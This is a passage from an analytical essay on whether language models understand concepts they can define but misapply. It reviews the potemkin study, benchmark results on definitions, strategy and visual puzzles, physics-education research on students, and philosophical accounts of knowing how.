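After doubling, the overall rate in the MMLU test is 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They reason that every disagreement requires a mistake, either in the model's answer or in its grading of a correct answer. The true number of mistakes should be higher, because a mistake goes unnoticed when a model approves its own wrong answer.

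In one example, Claude correctly answers an MMLU question about second cousins. It then writes a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Claude answers that they are third cousins, but wrongly rejects this answer when grading it. The answer was correct because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers.

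A grading mistake can show that a model is confused about a concept, but it can also have other causes. The prompt tells the model to accept an answer only if it is "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a model that understands the concept may still reject a correct answer that has too little explanation.

To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also asked each model to put a subtle error into its answer and then grade the altered version, expecting the grade "incorrect". If the model changed the wording but accidentally left the answer right, a grade of "correct" would be accurate but would still count as a potemkin. The model would have failed to follow an instruction, but it might not have misunderstood anything.

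The test therefore gives a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but not on how often models misunderstood a concept. Doubling the rate makes 0.62 even easier to misread, because a model that answers every question correctly could still get that score. If it caught every altered answer but rejected 62% of its own correct answers, it would give the unexpected grade 31% of the time, which doubles to a potemkin rate of 0.62.

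### Can models recognize a correct definition?

Some models do reject correct material this often. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing some words with related ones. They then asked five models whether each definition was correct, testing one of the models both with and without reasoning.

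| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

Guessing or rejecting every definition would give an average of 50%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning did not do much better, because it rejected nearly all the false definitions but also most of the correct ones. A model as strict as Gemini 2.5 Flash would get a potemkin rate of about 0.68 in the MMLU test, even if it answered every question correctly and altered its answers as instructed.

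These results seem to cast doubt on the finding that models defined 94.2% of concepts correctly. If models can't recognize a correct definition, they may not know the terms as well as their own definitions suggest. However, the test may be seriously flawed. The printed prompt has a space for the definition but none for the term. For example, one of the correct definitions describes a variable that sets a neural network's structure and how it is trained. Unless the prompt also includes the term "hyperparameter", the model can't tell whether the definition is right.

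Some of the false definitions are also fairly good. The standard defines demand paging as moving pages of data from auxiliary to main storage only when a program needs them. The false version leaves out "to main storage", but Claude Opus 4.6 accepted it and mentioned in its explanation that the pages go into main memory. It had filled in the missing detail from its own knowledge, as a human expert might. Opus caught 83.2% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase.

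Ejaz and colleagues also read samples of the models' explanations. When models rejected correct definitions, they usually invented a fault or misread the text. But 62% of the criticisms that GPT-5.2 with reasoning made of correct definitions were accurate but too strict. These explanations support the finding that models are often unreliable judges of definitions, though the missing term could explain many of the invented faults.

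The two studies also tested definitions differently. Mancoridis and colleagues let models define fairly well-known concepts in their own words, while Ejaz and colleagues tested whether models accepted the exact wording of a technical standard. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### Describing a strategy and carrying it out

Newer models can also describe a principle but fail to apply it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a standard model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, on a simple economic model of competition. Two cafés choose where to open and what to charge, and each tourist picks the one with the lower total of price and walking cost. A language model might state that the cafés should be far apart but fail to calculate the right price.

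For three of the eight questions, an automated judge, GPT-5.2, gave separate scores for identifying the right principle and for applying it correctly. These questions require inferring something hidden, such as a rival's costs from its prices. Each model gave 27 answers under each of five sets of instructions. The table shows the number of correct answers, converted from Singh's percentages.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1-mini: principle | GPT-4.1-mini: execution | GPT-5-mini: principle | GPT-5-mini: execution |
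|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Commit to a framework first | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Look for contradictions | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Argue against your own answer | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 37 of 135 answers but applied it correctly in only one. The gap is much larger than in the potemkin study, but the questions also require harder calculations.

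Singh concludes that separating the phases completely closed the gap for GPT-5-mini, since the model then had seven correct identifications and seven correct executions. But the totals became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often than before. Correct executions rose only from five to seven, which could easily be due to chance.

The equal totals may also come from different answers. Under these instructions, Singh's table still lists a gap of 14.8% (4 of the 27 answers), which probably counts answers with the right principle but the wrong execution. If so, only three answers got both right, and four carried out the calculation correctly without identifying the principle. The gap was eight answers without special instructions, so separating the phases seems to have halved it.

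*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) looks for a similar gap in how models use the methods of famous investors. For example, the first step in Warren Buffett's method is to check whether the investor understands the business. Buffett has said that pharmaceutical companies are outside his area of competence, so a model applying his method should reject a pharmaceutical company immediately. A model that goes on to analyze the company's share price has failed to apply the rule, even if the analysis is good.

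Chen and Qu tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash without giving them any documents. All four models scored higher overall on questions that ask for an investor's whole procedure than on questions about how the investor defines a criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.932 on the procedure questions and 0.916 on the definition questions. Chen and Qu had expected scores to be lower on the procedure questions.

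Chen and Qu argue that the overall score rewards fluent writing and hides mistakes in the procedure, so they also graded each step separately. A model gets no credit for a step it doesn't mention. Otherwise, its score for the step is the average of three scores, for naming the step, reaching the right verdict and including the required details.

| Model | Reconstructing a procedure | Applying it to a scenario |
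|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.770 | 0.574 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.774 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.501 | 0.405 |

On the same questions, the strongest models got overall scores of over 0.9 but step scores of about 0.77, which Chen and Qu interpret as a gap in procedural knowledge. But the two scores use different scales, and reconstructing a procedure from memory is itself a recall task. The comparison between the columns is more relevant to application, and every model did worse when it had to apply a procedure to a scenario.

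Even this comparison is weak. Only 12 scenario questions have step scores, and they may involve different investors. A response can also lose points by leaving out details. A model that named every step and reached every verdict correctly but gave only 31% of the details would score 0.77. Differences between models' overall scores are even harder to interpret, because Chen and Qu used different judges for different models.

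### Applying the same rule ten times

A single correct application doesn't show that a model can apply a rule reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a case in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although decoding should work the same way for both.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency with 1,600 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows three pairs of colored grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as recoloring every object inside a box. It must then apply the rule to ten new grids and get every cell right.

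The researchers tested eight open reasoning models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and 9B, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, Qwen3 32B and 8B, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Qwen3.5 27B did best, solving 63.48% of the new grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

The gap between 93% and 23% is partly because getting ten grids right is much harder than getting one. But if the model had a 63.48% chance on every grid and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, far less than 23%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in particular puzzles. It applied some rules reliably and others only some of the time.

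Models don't have to state the rule in these puzzles, so the puzzles can't measure how often a model misuses a rule it has described correctly. A model can also solve one grid with the wrong rule. For example, "recolor everything inside the box" and "recolor the red objects inside the box" give the same result when everything in the box is red.

Faulty puzzles probably don't explain most of the failures. Mondorf and colleagues checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% with inconsistent or ambiguous rules. In 68.88% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, though not necessarily the same model.

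Performance also varied by concept. Qwen3.5 27B solved 83% of the grids in puzzles about the center of an object or grid, but 40% in puzzles about order, 36% for same and different, and 33% for counting. The counting score may be low partly because the count was displayed in an unusual way, as colored stripes laid over the original grid.

Another experiment suggests that finding the rule is a large part of the difficulty. The researchers trained a small model called VARC from scratch on the example pairs. With three pairs per puzzle, it solved 17.59% of the new grids and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 pairs, it solved 77.4% of the grids and completed 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the much larger reasoning models did with three pairs.

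## Does the gap show that models do not understand?

A model that can define a haiku but writes a bad one seems not to understand haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues turned this intuition into an argument about exams. No exam can cover every use of a concept, so examiners infer understanding from a few answers. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exams without understanding the concepts.

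### The keystone argument

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with one well-chosen question.

To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts that are relevant to a concept, including possible examples and definitions. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 (valid) or a 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have. A *keystone* is a set S of texts, as small as possible, for which the following is true of every f in Fₕ:

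if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A person who judges every text in the keystone correctly must have the right concept. For example, suppose people could have only the first three ideas of a haiku in this table, while a model could also have the fourth. The columns show which three-line poems would count as haikus under each idea.

| Idea of a haiku | 5, 7, 5 syllables | 5, 8, 5 syllables | 5, 9, 5 syllables |
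|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| The middle line has eight syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The middle line has seven or nine syllables | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone on its own, because only people with the correct idea reject it. But a model that allows seven or nine syllables in the middle line also rejects it, so it passes the test and then wrongly accepts the 5-9-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, meaning that f agrees with f* on the whole keystone although f ≠ f*. An examiner could catch it by adding the 5-9-5 poem, but would first have to think of a mistake that no person makes.

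Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (Fₗ = Fₕ). This condition is stricter than necessary, because a test also works when models have misunderstandings that people don't, as long as it detects all of them. Showing that a test is invalid for models therefore requires showing that it misses some of these misunderstandings, not just that models have them.

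Exam scores still have some value under this argument. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. They object to inferring from those scores how well the model can use the concept in other ways, which is usually what people care about.

The formal definition also allows no errors, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in a single poem has the wrong interpretation. A model that accepts a poem in one conversation and rejects it in another doesn't have a single function f, so the definition doesn't quite cover the inconsistent models in the study.

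The potemkin study used a single definition as the keystone for each concept, so its argument depends most on the premise that any person who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues say this is true by definition, because only people who understand a concept can pass its keystone. But whether a particular definition is a keystone is a question of fact. If people who define a concept correctly also misuse it, then the definition isn't a keystone, and the models' errors aren't potemkins in the paper's own sense. They would still be errors, but they would no longer show that models differ from people.

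The study didn't include a human comparison group. However, physics teachers have been collecting evidence on a very similar question since the 1980s.

### Students who can state Newton's laws

Newton's third law is that when two objects interact, they exert equal and opposite forces on each other. So when a heavy truck hits a light car, the force on the car is as large as the force on the truck. *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (Hestenes, 1998) reports that in a typical university physics course, nearly 80% of the students could state this law at the start, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. If both figures cover the same students, at least four out of five of those who could state the law still didn't fully understand it after the course.

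Hestenes mentions these figures only in passing and doesn't explain how the students were graded on stating the law, so the figures are too imprecise to compare with a potemkin rate. But the gap is so large that stricter or looser grading is unlikely to remove it. Hestenes explains the gap by saying that students often "respond to the form of the technical language rather than its meaning", and critics say something very similar about language models.

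The evidence on understanding comes from the *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992), a multiple-choice test designed to avoid technical language. Each question offers the Newtonian answer and several wrong answers based on common beliefs, such as that a heavier object exerts a greater force or that a moving object must have a force pushing it. The test covers 28 such misconceptions. Random guessing would score 20% on average, and Hestenes and colleagues treat about 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms.

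| Course | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular physics | 27% | 48% |
| Arizona high schools, honors physics | 33% | 56% |
| Arizona State University | 52% | 63% |
| Harvard University | Not reported | 77% |

These questions look trivial to physics professors, but even the Harvard average was below the threshold. The scores may also overstate students' understanding. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers, those who didn't understand a concept fairly often chose the right option for a bad reason, while those who understood it rarely chose a wrong one.

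The problem can last into graduate school. Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics, and only two really understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on an object equals the weight of the fluid it displaces, but they didn't know that the force comes from the difference in pressure between the top and bottom of the object.

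Students also learned much less from ordinary teaching than their teachers assumed. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students and calculated how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

g = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before).

At Arizona State University, for example, g was (63 − 52)/(100 − 52) = 0.23. This was also the average for the 14 traditional courses, which relied mostly on lectures. In the 48 courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback, the average was 0.48. Most instructors sent in their own results, so the sample probably contains too many successful courses, as Hake acknowledges.

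### When students can calculate but not explain

The physicist Eric Mazur saw a different gap at Harvard. *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (Mazur, 2007) describes how he gave students a version of the test by Hestenes and a colleague. One student asked whether to give the answers taught in class or the ones that seemed natural.

In 1991 Mazur put two problems about electric circuits on the same exam. One asked what would happen in a simple circuit when someone closed a switch, and needed no calculation. The other covered the same ideas but required setting up and solving two equations. Of the students, 39% did much worse on the conceptual problem, 52% did about equally well on both, and only 9% did worse on the calculation, which most physicists would expect to be harder. Some got full marks for the calculation and none for the conceptual problem, and Mazur concluded that they had memorized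 a recipe.

Unlike GPT-3, which could recite a rule but not reliably calculate with it, Mazur's students could calculate but did not grasp what the circuit would do. Correct calculations are therefore not proof of understanding either. Reasoning models now score above 90% on school mathematics, which shows that they can carry out the procedures, but a question with no familiar procedure might still reveal a misunderstanding, as it did with the students.

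### What the physics results mean for the keystone argument

The results support the idea that human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Hestenes and colleagues could list 28 misconceptions and write a wrong answer for each, and Swackhamer was amazed at how closely the interviews repeated earlier ones. But the results contradict the assumption that a correct definition rules these misunderstandings out, since a definition is clearly not a keystone for Newton's third law.

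Defenders of the argument could reply that forces are a special case. People spend years pushing and throwing things before they take a physics course, so they arrive with strong beliefs that memorizing a law doesn't change. Hardly anyone starts out with beliefs that conflict with the definition of a haiku. This is a reasonable point, so we can't assume the physics figures apply to the 32 concepts in the potemkin study. But a student could also easily define some of those concepts, such as mixed-strategy equilibria in game theory, without being able to use them.

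People are not perfectly consistent either. Hestenes and colleagues note that two of their questions about Newton's third law look very different to most students, though the same law answers both. They describe commonsense beliefs as vague, with meanings that depend on the situation. The formal argument represents each person's idea of a concept as one fixed function, which makes people look more consistent than they are.

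The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that a good score on the physics test would be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student, even though students can also fail to apply laws they can state. The test works because its wrong answers come from interviews with students, so a student with a misconception will usually find it among the options. A language model might have a different misconception that is not among them, and could then choose the right answer by elimination. The test has also been in print for decades, so many models have probably been trained on it.

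### Knowing that and knowing how

When the psychologist John Anderson wrote about the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge in 1983, he drew on the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had separated *knowing that* something is so from *knowing how* to do something. Ryle was arguing against the view that knowing how is just a matter of knowing the right facts.

One of Ryle's arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Adding more such facts won't help, because the student would have to apply each of them too. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule shows itself "in performances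 which conform to the rule", not in quoting it.

On this view, a model that recites PEMDAS and then answers 3 to (1 + 1) × 2 knows a fact about the rule but does not know the rule. This is not paradoxical, since anyone can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Ryle also held that knowing how comes in degrees, while knowing a fact does not. A model that applies a rule correctly 70% of the time would then partly know how to use it, and we wouldn't have to choose between full understanding and none.

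Stanley and Williamson (2001) replied in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. For a person to know how to ride a bicycle, there must be a way of riding that they know is a way for them to ride. An obvious objection is that someone can know this and still fall off. A swimming instructor could point to a swimmer and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." If the beginner believes this, they have learned a true fact about how to swim, but they may still be unable to swim.

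Stanley and Williamson answer that the person must grasp the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, roughly in a way that can guide action. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* uses this condition to distinguish Hannah, who can ride, from Sue, who has only read books about riding. Many philosophers find the condition obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces the ability under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the condition can't rescue the view.

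The two views agree more than they seem to about a model that states a rule and misapplies it, since neither treats reciting the rule as enough. Ryle would say that the model lacks an ability, and Stanley and Williamson would say that it lacks a piece of knowledge in practical form. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn mathematical procedures from many worked demonstrations, which fits Ryle's remark that "procedures can only be inculcated". But the finding doesn't refute Stanley and Williamson, who could say that a learner comes to grasp the relevant fact in a practical way through practice.

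The philosopher Carlotta Pavese later made a proposal with more specific consequences. Pavese compares practical knowledge of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into basic operations the system can carry out. Whether a model knows how to do something would then depend on the operations available to it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did far better at elementary mathematics when it could write out its steps. On Pavese's account, we could say it knew how to solve many of these problems in writing but not in a single pass.

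### Three readings of the gap

Philosophy doesn't settle how much a particular model understands, and researchers disagree. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers. Asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", 51% said yes and 49% said no.

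When a model states a rule but misapplies it, the model may not understand the rule at all, may understand it partly or unreliably, or may understand it without the test showing this. We expect these possibilities to lead to different results when an experimenter changes the test.

| Reading | If the experimenter removes superficial clues | If the experimenter changes the format or allows written steps |
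|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Accuracy falls to about chance | Little improvement |
| Partial understanding | Accuracy falls somewhat, mostly on unusual or complicated cases | Some improvement |
| Understanding that the test doesn't elicit | Accuracy hardly changes | Most errors disappear |

**No understanding.** Mitchell and Krakauer give a clear example of a model that failed when clues to the answer were removed. BERT, an early language model from Google, had to pick the statement that was consistent with a short argument. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not permanently lose the right to vote, and the options were that car theft is or is not a felony. BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the options helped to predict the answer. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did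 no better than guessing.

Newer models don't collapse in this way, but some still depend on clues. In the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. But clues in the answer options can't explain everything the best systems do, because the computer-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture involved no answer options.

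Some critics deny that language models understand for a different reason. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as completely dismissive of the idea that these models understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer report one argument from this side of the debate, that models learn the form of language from text but have no experience to connect it with. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle. If this argument is right, it applies equally to a model that never misuses a rule, so the size of the gap between recall and application is not evidence for or against it.

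The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue instead from the mistakes models make. The gap supports their case, but better models can weaken it. Mancoridis and colleagues are close to this position, since they write of models that pass exams without truly understanding a concept. But they also suggest that models may comprehend concepts in fundamentally different ways from people, which is not the same as failing to comprehend them.

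**Partial or unreliable understanding.** This reading fits models that do far better than chance on new cases but fail on harder ones. GPT-4, for example, explained nearly all of the simplest diversity jurisdiction cases correctly but made more mistakes when there were more parties and claims. In Mondorf and colleagues' visual puzzles, the best model seems to have understood some rules well and others only partly.

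Most of the researchers whom Mitchell and Krakauer place on the optimistic side hold some version of this view, arguing that models do understand language, though not yet as well as people. One group holds that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Even some pessimists grant models a little understanding. An opinion piece that Mitchell and Krakauer quote calls models "doomed to a shallow understanding".

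Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models might have a new kind of understanding, rather than less of the human kind. They describe human understanding as based on compact models of cause and effect that need little data, such as Newton's account of the planets. A system that predicts protein shapes from an enormous number of correlations may work very differently and still do the task better. *Understanding Understanding* proposes defining understanding relative to a chosen set of questions, answers and explanations. A model could then understand haikus for the purpose of defining them but not for writing them.

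The weakness of this reading is that it fits almost any score between chance and 100%. It is informative only if it predicts which cases a model will get wrong, as the number of parties and claims predicts errors on diversity jurisdiction.

One reading of the gap is that models have understanding that the test does not elicit. Morris defended this reading for Moral Scenarios, where changing the answer format removed most of the difficulty for some models. Models also scored much higher in elementary mathematics when prompted to write out their steps, which is further evidence because the prompt didn't teach them any mathematics.

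Hestenes and colleagues saw something similar in people. Three of the graduate students they interviewed misapplied Newton's third law but corrected each mistake when the interviewer's questions drew attention to it. This example also shows why hidden understanding is hard to prove. The questions may have brought out an understanding the students already had, or they may have taught the students the law. Hestenes and colleagues favored the second explanation. Worked examples and hints in a model's prompt raise the same problem. Better performance after a change to the test is good evidence of hidden understanding only if the change adds no information about the concept.

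Better test conditions don't always help. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning in the potemkin study and still failed about half of the editing tasks. Poor tests can also make a model look better than it is. Mitchell and Krakauer worry mainly about this, because models can pick up patterns in a test that its designers never noticed. They therefore call for methods that examine how a model reaches its answers as well as how many are right.
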